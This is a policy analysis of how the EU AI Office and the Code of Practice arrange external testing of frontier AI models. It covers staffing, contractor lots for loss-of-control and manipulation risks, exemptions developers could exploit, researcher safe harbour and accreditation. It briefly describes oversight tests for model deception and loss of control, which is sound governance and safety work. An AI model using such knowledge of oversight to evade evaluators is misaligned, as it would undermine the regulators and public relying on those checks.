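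For now, the Commission's flexible approach is probably right, but it would be easier to defend if there were a rule about where experts can work afterward. The Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on taking jobs with developers for 12 months after an appointment, but the Regulation doesn't include one. An expert could finish testing a developer's model and start working for that developer days later. Oddly, the Regulation is stricter about outside lawyers and technical experts who see the Commission's confidential files on a developer's behalf. For three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or one of its competitors.

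The Regulation also does not require the Commission to publish an expert's name or explain why it accepted someone with recent ties to a developer. Unless the Commission does so voluntarily, outsiders will have little way to judge whether it has used its discretion well.

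## How much testing the AI Office can do without outside help

The AI Office probably can't do most of the testing itself yet. If it could, the Commission would need fewer outside experts. The Office has a few dozen people who specialise in the most capable models. They can run some tests and check other people's work, but there are too few of them to test every leading model for every systemic risk.

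### Staff, money and computing power

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, most of them outside its AI safety unit. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), the unit had over 40 staff when Virkkunen answered a question from a member of the European Parliament, some time before enforcement began. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in September.

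If the unit divided 40 people equally among the five kinds of systemic risk the Commission lists, each kind would get eight people. Besides testing models, those eight would have to read developers' safety reports and question companies about incidents, and some of them would be managers.

The AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), but it is unclear how many of them will test models. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) linked the Office's plan in late 2025 to hire 53 people to its wider role in enforcing the Act and to a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under supervision. Lawfare notes that the Digital Omnibus, as first proposed, also made the Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model.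 Staff who are checking whether a chatbot follows the rules for products aren't free to test whether its model can help build a weapon.

The AI Office has struggled to hire specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the Office was advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very little tax to pay, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn over $1 million. Applicants had to be EU citizens, and there was political pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment took several months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office has still hired people from Oxford University, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, but at least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

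Several outsiders have proposed a much larger team. Pour Demain, one of the policy groups behind the open letter on enforcement, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare reports this number but doesn't explain how Pour Demain reached it. Eight think tanks have since asked the Commission for the same number, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already argued for at least 200 people in the Office's safety and compliance units.

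These figures are hard to assess without knowing how many models the Office would test each year and how many hours each test would take. They don't look excessive, though, given that the UK institute had about 250 staff in August 2025 and has no law to enforce.

Computing power may be less of a constraint than staff. When the Office tests a model through a developer's API, the model runs on the developer's computers. The Office needs a lot of computing power of its own mainly when it retrains a model from its weights or simulates a large network for an agent to attack. It has also sought help from contractors with this.

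### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety. The contracts were worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five of them each cover a type of risk:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
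2. cyber offence
3. loss of control
4. harmful manipulation
5. "sociotechnical" risks, a loose term for harms that depend on how people and institutions use AI

Lot 6 covers tools for all of these areas, including cloud infrastructure and software for testing agents on long, complicated tasks.

The contractors for the first five lots have similar jobs, though the amount of work varies. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what test result should cause concern. They then build new tests and fit existing public ones into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template so that officials can assess different models in the same way. The Office can ask for more complicated studies, such as red-teaming (attacks on a model's safeguards) or uplift studies (of how much a model helps people with a task). Between tests,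 the contractors brief the Office on new models and incidents.

The Commission will keep the new tests private, so developers can't train their models on the questions. But this also prevents outside researchers from checking the tests for mistakes.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, won Lot 1. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors add expertise in areas including test engineering. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes a three-year programme that includes assessments of leading models. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4, which covers manipulation. The winners of the other lots are less well publicised.

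The sums are small for this much work. If the Commission spread the money evenly over six lots and three years, each lot would get about €500,000 a year. That might pay for a handful of specialists, and the members of a consortium would have to share it. A large uplift study, with many volunteers and trained supervisors, could use up much of that annual sum.

The pool of suppliers also seems small. SecureBio (2026) describes the work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio brings experience that the AI Office lacks, but tests from the same organisation could share a blind spot, so reassuring results for both governments would be weaker evidence than they appear.

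### Who decides what a result means

The AI Office can buy tests from contractors and still decide for itself whether a developer has complied with the Act. The tender notice describes the contractors' role as supporting the AI Office in its enforcement tasks. The law also reserves those tasks for the Commission, as the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) notes.

Suppose a contractor asks volunteers without scientific training to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Those with a search engine complete 25% of the steps correctly, and those with the AI model being tested complete 40%. The contractor can report the difference, how certain it is, and whether better prompting would probably have widened it. The AI Office then has to decide whether the extra help amounts to a systemic risk, whether the developer should have found it, and whether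 the developer's safeguards are good enough. These questions are partly legal, and the answers could lead to a fine.

The table shows roughly how the work could divide.

| Stage | Contractor | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the danger | Drafts scenarios and suggests what score should cause concern | Chooses the scenarios and sets the threshold |
| Build the test | Writes the tasks and scoring rules | Checks that they measure the right thing |
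| Run the test | Can run it if the Office asks | Obtains access, and can run it instead |
| Interpret the result | Explains what could have made the score too high or too low | Compares it with the developer's own evidence |
| Judge compliance | No role | Decides, and defends the decision in court if necessary |

In practice the stages overlap. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that people often can't interpret a result properly unless they know in detail how the test was made. The threshold for concern is a particular problem. If a contractor suggests 35% and the Office simply agrees, the contractor has settled much of the case before anyone tests a model. To avoid this, the Office needs staff who could have built the test themselves, or at least know enough to argue about it.

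A contractor that moves from building tests to running them on a developer's model under Article 92 would presumably count as a Commission-appointed expert. The Commission would then have to check the contractor's independence, as it would for any other expert.

### What the UK institute can do

The UK's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it is a public body that tests the most capable models itself. About 90 of its 250 staff were technical in August 2025. It pays more than is usual in the British civil service and can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like a startup.

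Transformer, citing the Center for Future Generations, puts the institute's initial funding at £100 million and the AI Office's at €46.5 million. It doesn't say how many years each sum covers, so the comparison is rough. The gap in testing money is probably wider, because the Office also has to pay for its other duties.

Unlike the AI Office, the institute can't force a company to let it test a model, because the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. A company can offer access before release, when the AI Office's right to demand it is doubtful, but it can also refuse or limit the test. A company that disliked one report could allow less access the next time.

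In 2025 the institute also led the cybersecurity part of two joint testing exercises with other governments, and ran tests in both. For the second, on AI agents, it also supplied the statistical framework, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The institute has this expertise on its staff, while the AI Office can buy some of it through Lots 2 and 6 of its tender.

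### Running other people's tests

The AI Office also took part in these exercises. The ten-member International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) organised them and has published reports on three. Adan and colleagues used those reports to record what each member did.

The report on the November 2024 pilot exercise names only the three institutes that led it, so the AI Office's contribution is unknown. In February 2025 the Office joined the discussions and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results, but there is no record that it ran a model. The only tests the Office is recorded as running are the July 2025 cybersecurity tests, and it also studied what the agents did in them.

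| Member | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adan and colleagues call the Office's position "execution without design", meaning that it ran tests other members had written. Kenya's institute was in nearly the opposite position, since it wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing but Singapore ran them.

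Running a test well takes skill, and repeating someone else's test is a good way to find its flaws. But the people who design a test choose which dangers and languages it covers and how to score the answers. In the July exercise, human reviewers disagreed with automatic scorers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring. A team that only runs the test has to accept such a scorer or find the time to check it. The EU has 24 official languages, most of which other countries have little reason to test.

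The classification shouldn't count too heavily against the Office. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, and a missing entry doesn't prove that a member did nothing. The latest exercise also took place before the Office had enforcement powers and before FAR.AI announced its contract. Still, the published record as of mid-2025 shows that the Office could run a test but doesn't show that it could design one.

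### Should officials or outsiders do the testing?

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to get a test built. A public institute can do it alone, work with hired experts, fund outsiders to work independently, or leave it to the AI companies. For each test, they recommend first asking who is able to build it and then who is most suitable. The criteria include expertise, secrecy, urgency, cost and how much access to a model the work requires. The Commission's tender is closest to working with hired experts.

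The main attraction of public testing is independence. Officials don't need repeat business from the companies they test, whereas a private evaluator might. But the Commission has political interests. According to Uuk, the New York Times found that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed work on the AI Act, and McNeil reports that large EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. A test that embarrassed an American developer could become part of a trade dispute, and officials would know this when they planned it. Outside testers paid by the Commission might feel less of that pressure, provided they didn't also work for developers.

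Public bodies can also use classified knowledge. A test of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons could draw on what governments know about real weapons programmes, and some of that information can never be shared with a private company. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this advantage. Many biological tests measure ordinary skills, such as fixing a failed laboratory experiment, and people without a security clearance can write them. The advantage is also smaller for the AI Office than for the UK institute. National security in the EU is mainly the responsibility of member states, so the Office would often have to ask national governments for secrets they may not want to share.

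Only the Commission has the legal authority to demand access and impose measures. That is a good reason for a public body to make the final judgment, but it leaves open who should run the test, since the Commission can appoint an outsider to do it.

The best argument for using outsiders is their expertise. Much of the knowledge needed to build tests is in the private sector, and contractors can pay more than the Commission's pay scales allow and hire people who aren't EU citizens. However, the UK institute shows that a government can build expertise if it relaxes its hiring rules. Contractors also aren't necessarily cheaper, and they take much of what they've learned with them when a contract ends.

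Thurnherr and colleagues argue that when a danger is close and no good test exists, whoever can build one soonest should do it. Outsiders are often supposed to be faster, and a specialist company could well be, but only if it already has a contract. Otherwise, an official already at the AI Office could start much sooner. The Commission's tender took at least six months, from a notice published before August 2025 to FAR.AI's announcement in February 2026 that it had won. AI companies released several generations of models in about that time.

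Testing for every systemic risk also takes a wide range of experts, including biologists, hackers, psychologists and people who understand how agents deceive their users. A unit of 40 can't employ several of each. Contractors can fill the gaps, but someone has to coordinate them, and the same few organisations may work on several contracts.

Evidence from other industries doesn't clearly favour either side. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study by Stein and others of nine auditing systems. It found that public bodies, or private auditors they appoint, tend to do more of the work when the risks are high and the information is sensitive, as they are in tests for weapons and cyberattacks. The study also warned that too much public involvement can make the system less efficient.

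The AI Office could sensibly divide testing between contractors and its own staff according to how closely each test is tied to one company's model. Contractors can build many tests using commercially available models, without seeing a developer's secrets. Office staff could then run those tests on the model under investigation. This works less well when testers have to spend weeks adjusting their prompts and tools to a particular model, because building the test then requires about as much access as running it. In those cases the Office should probably appoint an expert or reserve its own best staff for the work.

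A small team also has to choose what to test. France's national evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It then advises trying a quick version of the test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. If the AI Office followed this advice, its specialists would focus on models where a bad result could lead to a formal request under the Act, and it would rely on developers' own evidence for many of the others.

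## Evaluators hired by developers under the Code of Practice

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must test a model with systemic risk before releasing it, and must normally have an independent external evaluator test it too. The evidence the developer sends to the AI Office is supposed to include the external tests. But the developer picks the evaluator, negotiates the terms and decides whether an exemption applies. The AI Office usually learns about those decisions around the day of release.

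### What Appendix 3.5 requires

The rule is in Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must assess weapons risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and must look for other systemic risks. An evaluator who tests only hacking skills covers only cyber offence, so a developer may need several evaluators for one model.

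The duty to use outside evaluators is part of the full risk assessment that a developer carries out before release. The developer has to repeat the assessment if something undermines its case that the model is safe, such as a serious incident or a big upgrade. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least every six months, but it can reuse any part that is still valid, including an earlier external test. Quick automated checks during training don't require an outside evaluator.

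To be "adequately qualified", an external evaluator must have:

- significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security
- an agreement to protect commercial secrets, if the work involves any.

The Code's examples of suitable expertise for evaluation teams in general include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used test for the risk, and three years' work in a directly relevant field. Nobody examines or registers evaluators. The developer judges their qualifications and explains its choice to the AI Office afterwards, although it could one day consult the scores that the Office has proposed.

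Under the Code's glossary, an "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its affiliates, and must be free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. Unlike Commission-appointed experts, who must be independent of every developer, an external evaluator can work for a rival.

The Code does not specify how much money makes an evaluator financially dependent. The definition can hardly exclude every evaluator that accepts a fee, because few developers could then hire one. An evaluator is presumably independent if it could carry on without the client and dependent if it would have to close, but the cases in between are unclear.

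The developer must give external evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. At least 20 business days for the evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods. The developer cannot store or analyse the evaluator's inputs to the model, or the resulting outputs, without the evaluator's permission.

### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

A developer doesn't need an external evaluator for a given risk if the new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

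The developer then compares the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer can disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model materially riskier.

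Suppose a company released model A in May 2025 and now wants to release B, a smaller and cheaper version. It gives both models 200 short hacking tasks. A solves 120 and B solves 118. B has the same tools and safeguards as A, so the company foresees no new kind of attack. It can skip the external test for cyber offence. This seems reasonable, because an outside evaluator would probably spend a month confirming that B is no more dangerous than A.

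A less careful company could claim that model B is "similarly safe" to model A even if no outsider has ever tested A. Models released before July 2025 qualify as reference models without going through the Code's process. Newer reference models have to complete that process, but their developer may have used the other exemption because it never found an evaluator.

The margin of error is another weak point. A score of 60% has a sampling error of about 7 percentage points in either direction on 200 tasks and about 14 points on 50 tasks. A company could therefore pass off a real improvement as noise more easily by running a smaller test. The word "negligible" should rule this out, and the Code also requires a safety margin for measurement error, but the company does these calculations itself.

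Short tasks can also miss the ability that matters. Even if B is much better than A at planning a day-long attack, the two might get the same score on ten-minute exercises. The company is supposed to account for known differences, but it will only know about this one if it has run longer tests.

A company might also try to use B as the reference for C, and C for D, with a small gain each time. The Code probably doesn't allow this, since a reference model must have completed the full assessment, and B and C would each have skipped part of it. It would be better if the Code ruled this out explicitly.

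If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete every step it skipped for the new model. The exemption doesn't require the developer to take the new model off the market during that time.

### The exemption for a failed search

Under the Code, a developer can also go without an external evaluator if it fails to appoint a qualified one despite "early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must also have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. Without an external evaluator, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

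The 20 days are only an example, and the Code doesn't define "early", but counting back from a release date gives a rough limit. Suppose a company plans a release for Monday 1 March 2027. Ignoring public holidays, a call that opens on 4 January closes on 29 January, and a 20-day test then runs from 1 to 26 February. That leaves no time to sign a contract, check the evaluator's security or fix anything the test finds, so a serious search would have to start well before Christmas.

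Suppose the company does start early and needs an outside evaluator to test for harmful manipulation. Two groups respond to its call. One has poor security. The other is well qualified but wants a higher fee than the company will pay, and they fail to reach a deal. The company decides that the risk is acceptable even without an outside test and releases the model on time.

The final Code of Practice arguably lets a developer find a qualified evaluator, refuse to meet its price and still claim an exemption from external evaluation. A developer could also set unreasonably high standards and reject every candidate. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* probably didn't allow this, because it excused developers that failed to "identify" a qualified assessor after "a good faith effort". The final version excuses those that fail to "appoint" one, and no longer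 mentions good faith.

A developer that offered an evaluator two days for a month's work would not meet the Code's standard for adequate time. Signatories also accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose, so the AI Office could ask to see the call for evaluators, the applications and the correspondence, and reject a search that was only for show. But the Code doesn't require the developer to delay release, and "taking uncertainty into account" will change the decision only if the risk was already close to unacceptable.

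This exemption looks easier to abuse than the first, because the developer sets the terms that evaluators turn down. It should become harder to use as more evaluators enter the market. The European Commission could settle what counts as a proper search through the taskforce of signatories, which the AI Office chairs and whose job is to apply the Code consistently.

### Access for researchers after release

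Measure 3.5 of the Code covers testing after release. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the chains of thought (the notes a model writes while working on an answer). Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this requirement too.

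The developer publishes criteria for evaluators and selects from those who apply. It can be stricter about who gets the version of the model without safeguards, which is sensible because someone with bad intentions could apply.

Researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour often have to break its terms of use, and could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Signatories therefore promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not intentionally:

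- disrupt the service without permission
- access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law
- put public safety at significant risk
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The developer can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase a systemic risk.

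Only the developer makes this promise, so it wouldn't stop a prosecutor, or another company whose server the researcher damaged, from taking legal action. It also seems to cover only people to whom the developer has given this access, not those testing a model through an ordinary account. If a developer broke the promise, the researcher could complain to the AI Office, but the Code gives researchers no clear right to enforce it themselves.

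Oddly, evaluators who test a model before release don't get the same promise. The second draft guaranteed them that the developer wouldn't retaliate, for example by restricting their access. Appendix 3.5 has no such guarantee, although these evaluators probably have more to lose, since the developer may be a regular client. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement for external evaluations but asked for "robust safe harbor provisions" for evaluators in later versions. (The partnership is a nonprofit that works on responsible AI.)

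### What the AI Office and the public see

Results reach the AI Office through the Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer must provide by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results that help to explain the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also cover:

- any available reports from external evaluators
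- why the developer chose them
- what access and resources they had
- whether and how their findings influenced the decision to release the model.

If no outside evaluator tested the model, the developer must explain which exemption applies and why. Evaluators can send the description of their access and resources directly to the AI Office, so they can report if they had too little time.

If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must describe how outside evaluators influenced the decision, but needn't include their reports. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before officials read the evaluators' reports.

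A restrictive contract could also keep an evaluator's own words out of the Model Report, because the developer has to include external reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The Office could then use its legal power to request information. Evaluators keep control over whether to publish their findings.

The public gets much less information, because signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to name the evaluator or mention that there wasn't one. Developers don't have to publish a summary at all for a similarly safe model. A reader who finds no mention of an outside test can't tell whether the developer used an exemption or left the test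 out of the summary.

### How the rule changed during drafting

The experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final version. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first to 14 November 2024, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gives the dates of the other two.

| Version | When the developer needed an outside test before release | Who could do it |
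|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Always, to a "sufficient" extent | For example, the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | If it couldn't show that the model added no new risk, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself | The AI Office, or assessors that it had recognised or that met the criteria |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Unless the model was "sufficiently safe" | Independent external assessors |
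| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Unless the model is similarly safe or the search fails | Adequately qualified independent external evaluators |

The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* asked whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models. The drafters reported in their notes to the second draft that companies feared a system that would amount to official approval, and considered the market for evaluators too immature for a strict rule. Other groups wanted mandatory testing. The drafters responded by making the report due only at release and by letting developers disagree with their assessors, as long as they recorded the disagreement.

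The second draft also referred to a list of assessors recognised by the AI Office. A developer that chose one of them wouldn't have had to justify its choice. This was the closest the Code came to accreditation, but the final text contains no similar provision.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made outside testing the default again. The drafters had limited leverage, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies refuse to sign. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, several large developers had said they wouldn't sign the second draft. The exemptions in the final text may have been partly meant to persuade them to sign.

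### Should outside testing be mandatory?

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), published nine days after the third draft, argued that external evaluation should be mandatory. It compared internal testing to a company writing and grading its own exam. Evaluators of general-purpose models have wide freedom to choose their methods, so a company that wants a good result has many ways to get one. EU law already requires outside checks of medical devices and some machines, and very large online platforms must be audited every year. Soder and Oueslati argued that general-purpose models should be independently checked too, as syringes and boilers are.

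They also argued for independent testing on economic grounds. A large carmaker can insist that its suppliers get certified, but a small company that builds a product on a leading AI model usually has to accept the developer's terms. An independent test would give that company information about the model that it couldn't afford to gather itself. The cost would be minimal for a developer that spends millions or billions on training.

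Soder and Oueslati cite the scandals at Enron and Wirecard as reasons not to rely on internal checks, but both companies had outside auditors, whom they paid. The scandals are therefore better evidence for independent auditors than for merely external ones. The argument about small companies is good, but it depends on those companies seeing the results, and the Code doesn't give them access.

The Code's final text is fairly close to the proposal, which would have exempted developers from external assessment only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The Code includes this exemption and sets the same search period, expressed as 20 business days. But it also exempts similarly safe models and leaves out the proposed accreditation scheme, which the AI Office would have run.

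Industry objected mainly on legal grounds. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, so the Code should encourage external testing but not require it. The paper proposed limiting even this encouragement to cases where a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The Code's second draft had required external testing if either of the first two conditions was met.

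Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't specify who must do the testing. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to testing models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. A developer with an excellent internal team could reasonably argue that it has met Article 55 without hiring outside evaluators.

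This doesn't mean the Code must make outside testing optional. The recital's phrase "as appropriate" implies that internal testing is sometimes not enough, whatever the developer prefers, and the drafters saw the conditions in the second version as a way to identify those cases. A developer that disagrees with the conditions can decline to sign the Code and show compliance in another way.

The objection would be much stronger if the Code were compulsory, but the Commission and the AI Board confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool. The Decoder pointed out that the Commission could make the Code binding across the EU through an implementing act. That measure would turn an option in the AI Act into a duty, which would invite a legal challenge.

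Industry's practical objections were better. The *Key Considerations* paper argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders could test for systemic risks, and that compulsory testing might use up safety staff's time without adding much. A similar earlier paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving outsiders "non-restrictive" access and preferred options such as bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. The exemption for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one addresses the shortage, but it doesn't help a developer that hires a mediocre evaluator to meet the requirement.

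### Developers that haven't signed

Developers that haven't signed the Code don't have to follow Appendix 3.5 or give researchers access under Measure 3.5. They still have to comply with Article 55, and the AI Office has the same powers over them. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

Signatories acknowledge in the chapter that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore slightly overstates the benefit of signing when it says that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. But signatories do at least know what the AI Office expects. A company that hasn't signed must persuade the Office that its own approach is adequate, and if it uses only internal tests, it will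 have to explain why those were appropriate for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

A signatory that skips an external evaluation without a valid exemption breaks the Code but does not automatically break the law. It loses its easiest way of showing compliance with the Act, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of the Act before fining it.

### Who has used external evaluators so far

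Outsiders cannot easily check whether signatories are following Appendix 3.5, because there is no public register of the evaluators they have hired or the exemptions they have claimed. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, and xAI, which has signed part of it. Most of them probably have no model with systemic risk, so the rule applies to only a handful.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, using one model from each, and lists the Code's requirements alongside. The Code's safety chapter binds four of these developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI). The institute has taken a position on this subject in *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025), a lobbying declaration in Germany, which states that the Code should require checks by qualified and independent third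 parties.

The comparison also came too early to show much about compliance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 were already available when the Code was published. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the Act's duties began in August 2025. The Commission had also promised to be lenient with signatories for the first year.

Outside evaluators tested both models before release. OpenAI gave GPT-5 to evaluators including METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do by themselves. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the UK's AI Security Institute and to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. These tests mainly concerned loss of control. They don't show that a qualified outsider tested either model for harmful manipulation, or that the developer had a valid reason for not using one.

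The Model Reports should contain those answers, but the public can't see the full versions held by the AI Office. The Office itself seems to want to know more, since it asked developers how much access they give external evaluators in its first requests for information in August 2026. Without revealing trade secrets, it could publish a short table showing which models had been tested externally for each risk and which exemptions developers had used.

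## How the EU accredits testing bodies for other products

Most of the organisations that test lifts, toys and medical devices under EU law are private companies. Public authorities check them before they start work, monitor them afterwards and can stop them if they do the job badly. The AI Act applies this long-established approach to high-risk AI systems.

### From a standard to a notified body

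Suppose an Austrian testing company wants to assess AI systems that recognise people's emotions.

1. An international standard describes the staff, procedures and safeguards against bias that a competent testing body needs.
2. Austria's national accreditation body assesses the company against the standard. If the company passes, it gets a certificate for that specific task.
3. Accreditation bodies from other countries regularly check that Austria's does its own job properly.
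4. The company applies to Austria's notifying authority, which decides whether it also meets the legal requirements of the AI Act. Every member state must have at least one such authority under the European Commission's *Article 28*.
5. Austria notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under Article 30 of the Act, they have two weeks to object if the company has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. If nobody objects, the company can start work as a notified body.
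6. The accreditation body and the notifying authority keep monitoring the company. The first can suspend or withdraw its certificate, and the second its designation.

Accreditation is the preferred way to show that a testing body is competent, but a member state can use other evidence if it shares that evidence with the Commission and the other member states.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) sets the rules for accreditation bodies. Each country has only one accreditation body, which can't make a profit, offer consulting services or own shares in a testing company. A testing company must normally apply in its home country, so it usually can't choose a more lenient accreditor elsewhere. The people who decide whether to accredit a company must be different from those who assessed it.

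European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, organises their checks of each other and publishes the results. Once a body has passed, authorities throughout the EU must accept its certificates, so a laboratory accredited in Portugal doesn't need a second accreditation in Poland. Because the bodies take turns judging each other, they may be reluctant to be harsh.

### What the standards measure

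Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) describe the four main standards for testing bodies in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for Germany's accreditation body, so they have a professional interest in the system. The right-hand column below gives rough equivalents for general-purpose models, although nobody has to use the standards for these models.

| Standard | Who it is for | What it measures | Rough equivalent for an AI model |
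|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Whether they can produce valid results and know how uncertain those results are | Running 200 hacking tasks and reporting the score with a margin of error |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Whether they can examine something and make a sound professional judgement | Deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditors of management systems | Whether they can check how a company runs itself | Checking that a developer follows its own rules for releasing models |
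| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Whether they can weigh all the evidence and decide fairly whether to issue a certificate | Certifying that a model meets a safety standard, if a suitable one existed |

A body can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone doesn't show that a body can assess a technical system. European Accreditation recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's main third-party procedure because the assessor has to examine both the company's management and the system's technical documents.

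ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, covering, among other things, what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. A certificate from such a body shows that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but not that its latest model will refuse to help someone make a weapon.

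### How the AI Act uses notified bodies

Articles 28 to 39 of the Act apply this system to high-risk AI, but many high-risk AI systems don't need a notified body's assessment. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or marking exams checks the software itself. Notified bodies mainly assess two kinds of AI. The first is AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. The second is AI that uses biometric data to identify people, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions, if its maker hasn't fully applied official standards.

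Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection can't settle whether an AI system is safe, because the system may change as it learns or behave unpredictably. They want the assessor to check both the system and the company's procedures for dealing with problems. The original Act let the makers of some products skip the check on procedures, and the Commission's proposed amendments would have let others skip the check on the system.

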